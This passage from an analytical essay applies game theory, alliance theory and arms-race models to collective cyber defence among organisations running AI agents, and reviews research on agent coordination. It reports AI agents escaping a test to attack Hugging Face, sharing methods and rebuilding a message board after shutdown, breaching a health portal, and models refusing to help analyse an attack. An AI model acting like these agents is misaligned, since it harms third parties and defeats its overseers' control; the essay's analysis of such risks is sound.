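| **Bank does not** | Bank 20, hospital 42 | 40 each |

If the hospital protects itself, the bank does too, because protection costs it 17 and doing nothing costs 20. If the hospital doesn't, the bank would pay 17 for protection and still expect to lose 25 through infection, a total of 42. Doing nothing costs 40, so the bank does nothing. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both owners protect themselves and one where neither does. They can get stuck in the second, at a cost of 40 each, even though protecting themselves together would cost only 17 each.

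Two equilibria exist whenever the cost of protection lies between pL(1 − q) and pL, where L is the loss. Here, that range is 15 to 20. Within it, a credible promise is enough to get both owners to protect themselves, because an owner that expects the other to do so wants to do the same. Below 15, each owner protects itself whatever the other does. Between 20 and 40, the owners face a prisoner's dilemma that a promise alone won't solve, because both would be better off if both protected themselves, but each would gain by going unprotected.

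The numbers follow the airline version of the game, in which a bomb can pass harmlessly through one airline and explode on another. For computers, Kunreuther and Heal assume that infection from another machine is no more likely than a direct breach. Lowering q to 0.2 meets that condition, and both equilibria remain.

The difference between computers and aircraft grows with the number of owners, because malicious code can copy itself to every machine, while a bomb can explode only once. In the computer version with ten owners and q still at 0.25, an owner who protects itself while the other nine don't reduces its expected loss by only 1.5 (20 × 0.75⁹), compared with 15 when it has one unprotected neighbour. As the number of unprotected neighbours grows, the benefit approaches zero. The game leaves out measures that stop infection, such as separating one's own network from a partner's, which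 would improve this result.

### How a few owners can tip the rest

Each owner that protects itself makes protection more worthwhile for the others, so enough early adopters can lead the rest to protect themselves too. Suppose there are ten identical owners and protection costs each of them 10. An owner will then protect itself only if no more than two of the others remain unprotected. If seven owners commit to protection, the other three will therefore follow, but six committed owners would not be enough.

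A group much smaller than seven out of ten can be enough when owners differ, a case that *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) examines. Suppose a code host serves nine other organisations. If the host is unprotected, each organisation has a 25% chance of catching an infection from it, but passes one to another owner only 1% of the time. Direct breaches are as likely and as costly as before. Protection costs each of the nine organisations 17, but it costs the host 25, which is more than the host would save.

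Without intervention, nobody buys protection, and each of the nine customers expects to lose about 45. If the code host protects itself, each customer gains by doing the same, whatever the other eight do, and that customer's cost falls to 17. A payment of 7 is enough to persuade the code host, and it saves the customers almost 250 in total. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why security money may do more good at a central supplier than spread evenly among its customers.

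*Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) adds that the smallest group that can tip the rest is also the cheapest to persuade. Using this result requires knowing who can infect whom, but companies often don't know all their own suppliers, let alone their suppliers' suppliers. If protection costs an owner more than it would save even when everyone else is safe, that owner won't invest in it, however many others do so first.

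### Why companies withhold security information

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) found that companies have a reason to hold back information, even though sharing it seems easier than buying protection, since a company can give away a warning and still have it.

Suppose that Bank A and Bank B would each spend 12 on security if they worked alone, and that each agrees to share half of what it learns. In the simplest version of the model, Bank A then benefits from half of Bank B's spending as if it had spent the money itself, and vice versa. Each bank can cut its spending to 8 and remain as safe as before (8 + 4 = 12). If Bank A stops sharing but Bank B continues, Bank B must go back to spending 12. Bank A still receives the equivalent of 6 from Bank B, so it can cut its own spending from 8 to 6. Bank B has the same incentive to stop sharing,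 and if both stop, each must spend 12 again.

In this model, sharing takes no staff time and carries no reputational or legal risk. Bank A withholds information because sharing it would let Bank B spend less on security, and Bank B would then have less to share in return. This argument applies better to a long-term arrangement than to a single urgent alert. A bank that finds a poisoned package is unlikely to worry that one warning will lead the hospital to cut its security budget.

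Gordon and colleagues deliberately leave two other motives out of the model. A company may gain customers when a rival suffers a breach, and it may damage its own reputation by admitting to one. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an information sharing centre. The survey is old and doesn't show which motive mattered most.

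There are also selfish reasons to share. Fisher (2003) reported on a model by two Harvard researchers in which companies that share information about attacks become less attractive targets, though the researchers did not expect many of the benefits soon.

The harm from withholding information is easier to measure in phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank's website to steal passwords. Banks hire specialist companies to get the fake sites removed. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* describes how the Cambridge researchers Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton investigated why the average site lasted for days when these companies claimed to remove sites within hours. The companies were not sharing their lists of fake sites with one another. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, the lists of two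 large companies showed that the company responsible for protecting a bank was unaware of more than a third of the pages imitating it, though a competitor often knew about them.

Phishing sites stayed up about five days longer when the responsible company was completely unaware of them, according to a passage from the researchers that 4xsecurityteam's *Lack of phishing attacks data sharing puts $300M at stake annually* (2008) reproduces. Shostack + Friends Blog (2008) quotes their estimate that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. The researchers called their method "rough and ready", and the figure measures money at risk rather than money stolen. The five-day difference is stronger evidence, though some sites may have been harder both to find and to remove.

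Competition doesn't always prevent sharing. The abstract of the phishing study, reprinted by CircleID (2008), contrasts the anti-phishing companies with antivirus firms, which do share their data. Moore tried to persuade the anti-phishing companies to share theirs, but failed even with evidence of the harm caused by withholding it. Much of that harm fell on their clients and the public, while each company kept the commercial advantage of its own list of phishing sites.

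### Remedies

Reciprocity can give owners a reason to share without an outside authority. Bank A saves 2 by withholding once, but if Bank B responds by never sharing again, Bank A spends 4 more in every later round than it did under the agreement. Bank A therefore does at least as well by sharing honestly if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. This threat works only if Bank B can tell that Bank A is withholding, and a partner that sends no warnings may be hiding an attack or may not have had one.

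An association can offer benefits to members only. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association could require its members to screen bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that don't. In software, a code host could refuse updates from publishers that don't secure their accounts. Refusing a risky connection protects the members directly. Withholding warnings from outsiders is a worse idea, because an outsider who isn't warned can become the next source of infection. Tools, training and expert help are better benefits to reserve for members.

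Subsidies address unequal stakes. If the bank in the weakest-link example paid 60% of the hospital's security costs, the hospital would be willing to match the code host's effort, and reliability would rise from 50% to 80%. The bank's net benefit would rise from 43 to 54 after the payment, and the other two would also gain. In the infection game, a subsidy of just over 2 is enough to make each owner protect itself whatever the other does. A fine of the same size also works, and nobody pays it if everyone complies.

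Research on car theft shows how strong the case for a subsidy can be. Kunreuther and Heal cite work by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt on LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it deters them from stealing other cars as well. Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit, and that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of an additional device could be up to 15 times its cost. A visible burglar alarm, by contrast, may send the burglar next door. Decoy passwords that attackers can't recognise are more like LoJack, though the size of the effect for computers can't be inferred from the figures for cars.

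Liability makes an owner pay for the harm it passes on. If the bank had to compensate the hospital for infections, it would buy protection at any price up to 45 instead of 20. Varian finds that the right legal rule depends on the task. For total-effort tasks, the best rule makes the owner that can prevent failure most cheaply pay for everyone's losses. For weakest-link tasks, courts need to set a standard of care and hold owners liable only if they fall below it. In the three-owner example, the ideal standard would make the hospital spend slightly more than its safety is worth to it, so it might prefer to leave the shared system.

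Both kinds of liability require someone to work out who caused the harm. Investigators took months to trace the bag on Pan Am 103, and Hugging Face could not identify the source of July's attack until OpenAI searched its own files. Liability can also discourage the frank reports that collective defence depends on, and legal protection for sharing only partly resolves this conflict.

Insurance can help if one insurer covers enough of the group. When the bank and the hospital have separate insurers, the bank's insurer can take only 15 off the premium for protection that costs 17, because an unprotected hospital may still infect the bank. An insurer that covers both can require both to protect themselves and take 20 off each premium. Insurance can also make owners careless, so the insurer has to check that they do what they agreed to.

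Kunreuther and Heal derive these results from theory and don't test the remedies on real companies. Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member of a sharing group for the other members' losses, less a fixed rebate, which would give every company a reason to share fully. They assume that the organiser knows each member's potential losses and how spending reduces its risk, but no real sharing centre has that information. In 2003, Gordon and colleagues described the available evidence on incentives as largely anecdotal.

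### When agents make sharing almost free

AI agents can reduce the work of writing a warning, removing customers' details, translating it into another format and checking it on arrival. They can also make protection cheaper, which helps most where one reluctant owner holds back the group. If the cost of effort in the three-owner example fell from 10 to 5, total-effort reliability would rise only from 90% to 95%. The best weakest-link result would rise from 50% to 75%, because more effort would be worthwhile for the hospital.

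Reducing the cost of sending messages doesn't change the incentive that Gordon and colleagues identified, since their model already treats sharing as free. It also doesn't remove the risk of embarrassment, lawsuits or lost customers. A company's lawyers may take two days to approve a warning that its agent wrote in two seconds. A sharing scheme such as SAFE can promise confidentiality, but the details that make a warning useful may still let a rival guess which company was involved.

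Warnings that are very easy to send also create a problem for recipients. When sending a warning takes staff time, the effort suggests that the sender takes it seriously. If an agent can send thousands without using staff time, its owner has little reason to filter out the doubtful ones, and recipients have to spend more time checking. Agents can do some of this checking, but an urgent warning may still need a person's approval before anyone acts on it. Recipients could limit how many warnings each sender may mark as urgent, or trust a sender less after repeated false alarms.

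Agents may help more by letting owners commit in advance. Once the bank has found the poisoned package, warning others brings it mostly risk. But before anyone knows who will find the next one, each owner in a group of ten equally exposed owners can expect to receive nine warnings for every one it sends. An owner might therefore accept a rule that its agent reports certain findings automatically, even though it would later be tempted to stay silent. The owner can still change the agent's settings, however, and other members may not notice if it narrows what counts as a finding.

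## How far do alliances and arms races serve as a guide?

An owner that sets its agent to report findings automatically is making a promise it may later want to break. States make similar promises when they form alliances. Researchers have studied for decades who pays for an alliance, which threats lead states to form one and why members regret joining. They have also studied how states that only want to be safe can end up in an arms race. In applying this work to AI, it makes sense to treat the owner as the state and the agent as something like its army, because the owner makes the promises and pays the bills.

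### Who pays for an alliance

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated the protection an alliance provides as a public good. They concluded that members would together spend too little on it and that larger members would pay more than their proportional share.

This imbalance can arise without generosity or bad bargaining, because a large country has more to lose and would buy more defence than a small one even if it were alone. Once it has done so, the small country already has most of the protection it wants. In the earlier example with three owners, the bank paid for everything. Olson and Zeckhauser predicted a milder imbalance in real alliances, where small members still pay something, but a smaller share of their income than large ones do. They found this pattern in NATO's military budgets in 1964, but not in its joint programme of airfields, pipelines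 and other facilities, for which members had agreed in advance what percentage each would pay.

If AI companies behaved in the same way, the largest developers would do most of the work that protects everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic do some of this work by giving selected defenders access to powerful models, and Nvidia does some by releasing security tools. But companies rarely publish what they spend on other organisations' defence, so the NATO test is hard to repeat.

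These programmes also win customers and goodwill, so they are not purely public goods. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys the joint-product model as an alternative to the pure public-good model. In it, military spending benefits the spender privately as well as protecting its allies. A navy that deters a common enemy, for example, can also guard its own country's fishing grounds. A larger private benefit weakens the temptation to free ride. A developer gets credit for releasing a security tool but not for admitting that its agents escaped from a test, so we should expect many tools and few admissions, which is roughly what has happened so far.

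Olson and Zeckhauser returned to the subject in 1967 to consider comparative advantage, the idea that allies differ in what they can produce cheaply. A developer with a strong model can search common software for flaws at a lower cost than a hospital can, but the hospital's staff know which machines they can't switch off while a patient is using them. Dividing each task equally between them would waste both advantages.

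### Which threats bring owners together

Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states ally against whichever country threatens them most, whereas an older view held that they ally against the most powerful one. How threatening a country is depends on its power, proximity, ability to attack and apparent intentions. This helped him explain why most rich countries sided with the United States during the Cold War, although the American side was already stronger. Walt tested his theory on Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979, and found that states opposed a threatening power much more often than they joined it.

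Nvidia's alliance fits this theory fairly well. OpenAI had been powerful for years, but the alliance appeared within days of the attack on Hugging Face. The timing isn't conclusive, because the alliance also grew out of an earlier campaign for open-source AI.

Some of Walt's factors apply differently to AI agents. Physical distance hardly matters on the internet, where a hospital is "close" to any attacker who can reach the software it runs. An attacking agent's intentions are harder to judge than a state's, because the victim can't normally read the agent's reasoning. An agent's behaviour may also change overnight with a new model or instruction, faster than a country's foreign policy usually changes.

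Walt calls joining the threatening side "bandwagoning" and expects it mainly from weak states with no other allies. Companies may do it more often than states. After the July attack, Hugging Face joined OpenAI's scheme for trusted defenders. Joining made sense because OpenAI had strong models and most of the evidence, but it left Hugging Face relying partly on the company whose agents had attacked it. A business that builds its products on one developer's models would find it even harder to oppose that developer.

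### Abandonment and entrapment

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Glenn Snyder described two fears that come with an alliance. Abandonment means that an ally changes sides or fails to help. Entrapment means being dragged into an ally's conflict over interests that one doesn't share. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A firm promise reassures an ally but may encourage it to take risks, while a vague one keeps a state out of unwanted wars but may lead the ally to seek another partner. In 1914, Germany supported Austria-Hungary against Serbia partly because it feared losing its only dependable ally, and it was soon at war with Russia, France and Britain.

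Hugging Face experienced something close to abandonment when commercial models refused to analyse the attack, although no developer had promised to help and the refusals were automatic. In Snyder's account, a state fears abandonment more when it depends heavily on its ally. Hugging Face reduced its dependence by switching to a model it could run itself.

The bank, the hospital and the code host would risk entrapment if they agreed that their agents would act at once on any member's request. The bank's agent might ask the others to block a supplier that seems to be attacking the bank. The hospital's agent would comply, and the hospital would lose its link to a laboratory that uses the same supplier. If the bank was wrong, as early reports about the cloud company Modal were, the hospital would have harmed its own patients in somebody else's dispute.

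Owners can limit this risk by making a different promise for each kind of action. A firm promise to pass on evidence rarely drags anyone into a conflict, but a promise to disconnect a third party easily could, so members might agree only to consider requests to do so. The bank would then be less certain of help, as one would expect from Snyder's argument.

### The security dilemma

A country may build up its forces only to protect itself, but its neighbours can't be sure of that and may build up theirs in response. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the severity of this security dilemma depends on two variables.

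Arms races depend partly on the offence–defence balance, which is the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of defending successfully. When defence is cheaper, a country can counter its neighbour's new weapons for less than the neighbour spent, so both can be safe. Each has to outspend the other when attack is cheaper, and striking first may look like the best protection.

The other variable is whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Fortresses can't be used to invade, but tanks can be used for both defence and attack. A country that can buy purely defensive weapons can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. If it buys offensive weapons when defensive ones would protect it, its neighbours have some warning of its plans.

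| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers can't tell offensive from defensive means** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm heavily and may strike first | The dilemma remains, but states can be safe without threatening each other much |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression can still pay | Safest: peaceful states have little reason to fear each other |

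AI that finds software flaws belongs in the top row of the table. The search is the same whether the owner wants to repair a flaw or exploit it. The difference appears only afterwards, when the owner reports the flaw, keeps it secret or uses it. Even a repair can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what changed and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

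The same difficulty affects safeguards, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused its requests. OpenAI's test also had a protective purpose, since a developer has to measure how well its models can hack to manage the danger, but the test itself put another company at risk.

Other measures, such as keeping backups, separating networks and replacing old passwords, are clearly defensive because they don't give anyone a means of attack. Reporting flaws promptly can also reassure others, because an owner planning to exploit the flaws would lose by disclosing them. But it isn't perfect evidence of an owner's intentions, since the owner could report a hundred flaws and keep the most useful one secret.

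The dilemma applies only when both sides would prefer to be left in peace. A criminal gang wants money, and a bank doesn't frighten it into attacking by repairing its software. Jervis's argument is therefore more useful for relations between governments, and perhaps between rival developers, than for ordinary crime.

### Does more AI favour attackers or defenders?

Even if AI makes attackers and defenders equally better at finding flaws, the advantage can still shift from one side to the other, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their simple models of land invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. On land, an invader can pass through gaps between defending troops until the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border.

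A simplified version for software shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them, and they search independently. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker needs just one that the defender has missed. The chance that it has one is

1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]¹⁰

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
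|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. In the bottom row of the table, the attacker finds almost every flaw, but the defender has already repaired almost all of them.

The defender's recovery depends on the generous assumptions that there are few flaws and that the owner installs every repair. With 100 flaws instead of ten, the attacker's chance at the 99% level is 63%. With ten flaws but only four in five repairs installed, the chance is 90%. Finding flaws is therefore of limited use to a hospital that takes months to update its equipment. Programmers also keep adding new code, which brings new flaws.

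Evidence from real systems doesn't settle where on this curve defenders are now. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA announced the results of a contest in which automated systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, and they also found 18 real flaws. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, but only a few of the attacks succeeded, and its output sometimes included supposedly obtained passwords that didn't work.

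The events of 2026 suggest that attacking agents have become more capable since then. The agents that entered Hugging Face found new flaws and shared their methods without anyone directing them to. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions another case, in which Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. AI also helped the defence, as in Hugging Face's investigation. But these are separate incidents, and none allows a comparison of attackers and defenders with equal resources on the same software.

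Garfinkel and Dafoe's result concerns two sides whose resources stay equal as they grow, which may also be the wrong assumption. A large software company can probably keep pace with attackers, but a small clinic may not. If the attacker's chance of finding each of the ten flaws rises to 90% while the clinic's stays at 10%, the attacker is almost certain to get in.

### Richardson's arms race equations

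Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, modelled how two countries react to each other's weapons. His equations are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure restraint, such as that caused by the burden of paying for existing weapons. Finally, g and h stand for grievances that would lead each side to arm even if the other had no arms.

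Arms levels settle down if ab is greater than kl, so that restraint outweighs reaction. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the level at which side x stops:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

The formula for y has the same form, with ah + lg as the numerator. If ab is less than kl and both sides have grievances, both keep arming without limit.

Suppose both sides start with no arms and each has a grievance of 10. In the stable case, each side's restraint is 2 and its reaction is 1, so ab = 4 and kl = 1. In the runaway case, restraint is 1 and reaction is 2, so ab = 1 and kl = 4. The table gives each side's level of arms.

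| Years | Stable case | Runaway case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 191 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

One side can sometimes prevent a runaway by itself, because stability depends on the product of the two reactions. If both restraints are 1 and one side's reaction is 2, the other side can keep the race stable by holding its own reaction at 0.4. Arms still reach high levels, 150 and 70.

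Richardson found that the equations matched the military spending of Europe's two main alliances between 1909 and 1913. That is only a handful of data points, and nobody has measured the coefficients for AI agents. The model still helps us think about what automation might change. Agents can copy a successful tactic within hours, which increases k and l. An extra copy of an agent costs much less than an extra soldier, which reduces a and b. Both changes move a rivalry towards the runaway case.

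If automation made every part of the process 1,000 times faster, the stability condition would be the same, but three years of escalation would take about a day. Some forms of restraint won't speed up, though, even when agents can react at machine speed. A computing bill still arrives at the end of the month, and a manager may not look at the logs until Monday.

The equations also treat arms as a single quantity, although learning systems can change their methods as well as their effort. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) describes a loop in which teams of military drones and their opponents adapt to each other's improvements. An opponent may exploit a team's attempts to correct its mistakes. This position paper reports no experiments, but it gives a reason to doubt that k and l would stay constant.

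### Escalation between automated defenders

Entrapment becomes a more serious problem when agents can act before their owners know there is a dispute. Researchers at SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies conflict and arms control, describe how two countries' agents might escalate. An offensive agent learns that more aggressive attacks get through more defences. A defensive agent learns that active defence, which can include disrupting the attacker's systems, works better than passive defence. Without human oversight and rules for managing escalation, each side responds to the other with stronger attacks.

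This scenario is hypothetical. The closest precedent the researchers cite is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute fall in US share prices that cost about $1 trillion.

A defensive alliance could spread this kind of exchange to more organisations. Suppose an attacker takes over a clinic's server and uses it against the bank. The bank's agent strikes back by disabling the server. The clinic's agent records an attack by the bank and warns the hospital and the code host, whose agents automatically block the bank. Within a minute, four defenders are in conflict without any further action by the attacker.

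Requiring a person's approval could stop this at the first step. Someone at the bank might recognise the clinic's name and ring it before doing any damage. But an attack can continue while the defenders wait for approval. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took a recorded action every 22 seconds on average, and about every 11 seconds on the busiest day. A ten-minute wait that day would have given them time for more than 50 further actions, although most of their actions failed. The busiest day was also a Saturday, when approval may take longer than ten minutes.

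Whether an agent needs approval should depend on who would suffer from a mistake. An agent could cancel its owner's passwords or disconnect its owner's machines without asking, because the owner can usually reverse these steps. A hospital would need exceptions for equipment that patients depend on. An agent should need a person's approval to act against another organisation's systems, because this can harm innocent people and provoke a response. The US information-sharing act of 2015 makes a similar distinction, since its definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that breaks into or substantially harms somebody else's system.

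Short automatic pauses may help where people are too slow. US regulators reported in 2010 that a five-second halt in trading of an important futures contract helped end the flash crash. Agents could likewise stop after a fixed number of hostile exchanges and wait for a person. According to SIPRI, developers already have "circuit breakers" that require human intervention when an agent crosses certain thresholds, but these typically cover only one company's agents. No framework requires developers to test how their agents behave with competitors' agents. SIPRI's researchers propose neutral test environments where agents from different developers could meet.

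US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that AI should not take major military actions by itself, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement. Neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

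Even a clear rule could fail under pressure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless there are clear limits on which decisions people must make. Similarly, if a tired security worker approves every request, the approval step still causes delay but no longer adds much safety.

### Where the comparison breaks down

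An owner with enough computing power can start hundreds of copies of an agent in minutes, and a developer can change how they all behave with one update, whereas a country can't double its army overnight or give all its soldiers new beliefs. This makes it difficult to estimate another owner's strength, and it makes agents' promises less dependable. It also gives owners a way out of a conflict that states don't have, because they can switch off or retrain an agent that is escalating it. To do this, they have to know what their agents are doing. In July, OpenAI shut down the service that its agents were using as a message board, and the agents built a new one.

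Attackers are also hard to identify. An alliance deters an invasion partly by threatening to punish the invader, and it usually knows who that is. In July, Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker on its own, so a promise to retaliate together would have been useless, or dangerous if the allies had guessed wrong. Repairs and better access controls work against unidentified attackers, so they deserve a larger place in agents' defence than in traditional alliances.

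Companies that defend together are often competitors. An AI company may gain business when a rival suffers a breach, whereas a state rarely expects to gain commercially from the invasion of an ally. An ally can also be the source of the threat. OpenAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Collective security, which covers aggression by members, is therefore a closer comparison than an alliance against an outsider. Its record is discouraging, however. Italy was a member of the League of Nations when it invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and the other members' sanctions failed to stop it.

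Companies have an advantage over the League's members because they are subject to governments. Jervis and Snyder were writing about states, which have no higher authority to protect them or enforce their agreements. A government can require a company to report an incident, fine it for carelessness or order it to stop a test. Companies in the same country may therefore be able to use the law to solve a problem that states could solve only by trusting each other. This option is mostly unavailable when the owners are in rival countries.

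### The US–China incident channel

The US and China are rivals, so an arrangement between them is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, than an alliance. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported on 21 September that the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Their negotiators had just discussed AI during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

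Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington on 25 September. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House then announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that, three days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the dialogue, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide.

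The channel could ease the security dilemma by helping each government distinguish an accident from an attack. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, an early warning from Washington might prevent retaliation. The warning would have to be believable, since a government could also call a deliberate attack an accident.

A government can't warn another about an incident that it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. He suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would probably qualify. By that standard, the July attack would have qualified if Hugging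 Face's servers had been in China, but for the first week OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible.

Rivalry also limits what the governments will reveal. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, because details of an incident may expose a company's methods or a country's weaknesses. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow, but he still sees some value in talks that help both governments understand the risks.

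In a November speech, Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

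The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed the 27th as the date of the next round. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. Whether the meeting took place is unconfirmed.

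## Can agents from different developers work together in practice?

An agreement between owners, or between governments, is of little use if their agents can't work together. When the bank's agent warns the hospital's agent about the poisoned package, the two have no experience of working with each other. They run models from different developers and follow different instructions.

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged other researchers to build an agent that could join a team it had not prepared with. Members of an ordinary team can train together or agree on a plan beforehand, and designers can give a team of robots a common language. An ad hoc team has had none of this preparation, because different people programmed its members.

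Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called zero-shot coordination, which means succeeding at the first meeting. It is hard partly because agents are often trained by self-play, in which they practise with copies of themselves. Suppose two developers each use self-play to train an agent to warn its partner about software updates by sending a red or a green signal. One agent learns to use red for "malicious" and green for "safe", and the other learns the reverse. Each agent succeeds every time with its own copies, so training reveals no problem, but when the two agents meet, they respond wrongly to every signal.

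If training is equally likely to produce either colour convention, two agents trained separately will understand each other half the time. A third option is to send the file's test results, which any agent can interpret but which arrive too late in one case out of ten. Self-play favours the colours because they work 100% of the time in training, compared with 90% for the test results.

Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a training method that reverses this preference. The method randomly swaps interchangeable labels, such as the two colours, during training. The colours then work only half the time, so the agent learns to send the test results. It loses 10 percentage points with its own copies but gains 40 with unfamiliar partners. They tested the method in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only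 a few hints. The resulting agents could play with other AI systems and with people.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play can leave several equally good solutions that don't work together. For example, two report formats might serve equally well, but only if both agents use the same one. A tie-breaking rule fixes this, but the developers have to share the rule, and other-play was meant to let agents coordinate without such arrangements.

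### What language models already share

Agents based on language models all learned from human writing, so they don't have to invent their own signals. This seems to help them work together. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports Hanabi games that mixed xAI's Grok 3 Mini with OpenAI's o4-mini. When each model played with its own copies, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points out of 25 and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok player and one to four o4-mini players scored in between. Earlier agents trained by self-play usually did much worse with strangers than with copies of themselves. The evidence covers only one pair of models, and the researchers call it preliminary.

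Agents that share a language may still fail to make the same choice. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions in which players who can't communicate succeed only by choosing the same answer. People often manage this by picking an answer that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100 when choosing from the numbers up to 100. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on one set of questions and clearly worse on another.

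Models from the same family matched one another's choices substantially more often than models in mixed groups did. Longer reasoning didn't help and sometimes made coordination worse. One model produced elaborate arguments and then chose the first item on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the order. An instruction to choose the answer most culturally relevant to people brought mixed groups up to human performance or above it. Agreeing on even one line of instructions may therefore help owners more than letting their agents think for longer.

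### Searching for flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with groups of agents. All the agents ran versions of Anthropic's model, Claude, and in most tests every agent ran the same version. The results are therefore closer to self-play than to interaction between agents from different developers. Where copies of one model fail to coordinate, agents from different developers will probably struggle too, although their differences could help on some tasks.

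In one experiment on a task that defenders already do, Anthropic told 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could use a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

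The coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the coordinating agents also used more tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. They used 27 million, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. That is about ten flaws per million tokens for the coordinating agents and three for the independent agents. Roughly half of the flaws that the coordinating agents found were also outside the core directories that the independent agents were told to search. Without those flaws, the coordinating agents found about five per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

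Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the large group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. The group searched where flaws seemed easiest to find, built its own tools and began to specialise, whereas the independent agents covered the places they had to. Defenders who want thorough coverage have reason to use both methods. The choice of model also matters, since a coordinating group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

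This kind of search works well for agents with separate owners, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. The bank and the code host could each search the same package in their own way, then compare results. They would need to trust each other with the list of flaws, but their agents would hardly need to cooperate.

### Work that depends on a partner

Agents find it much harder to build something together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create an online fantasy game in 12 hours, using a shared code repository. All the games were bad, and it made little difference whether the agents chose their own teams, received set roles or took orders from a chief executive.

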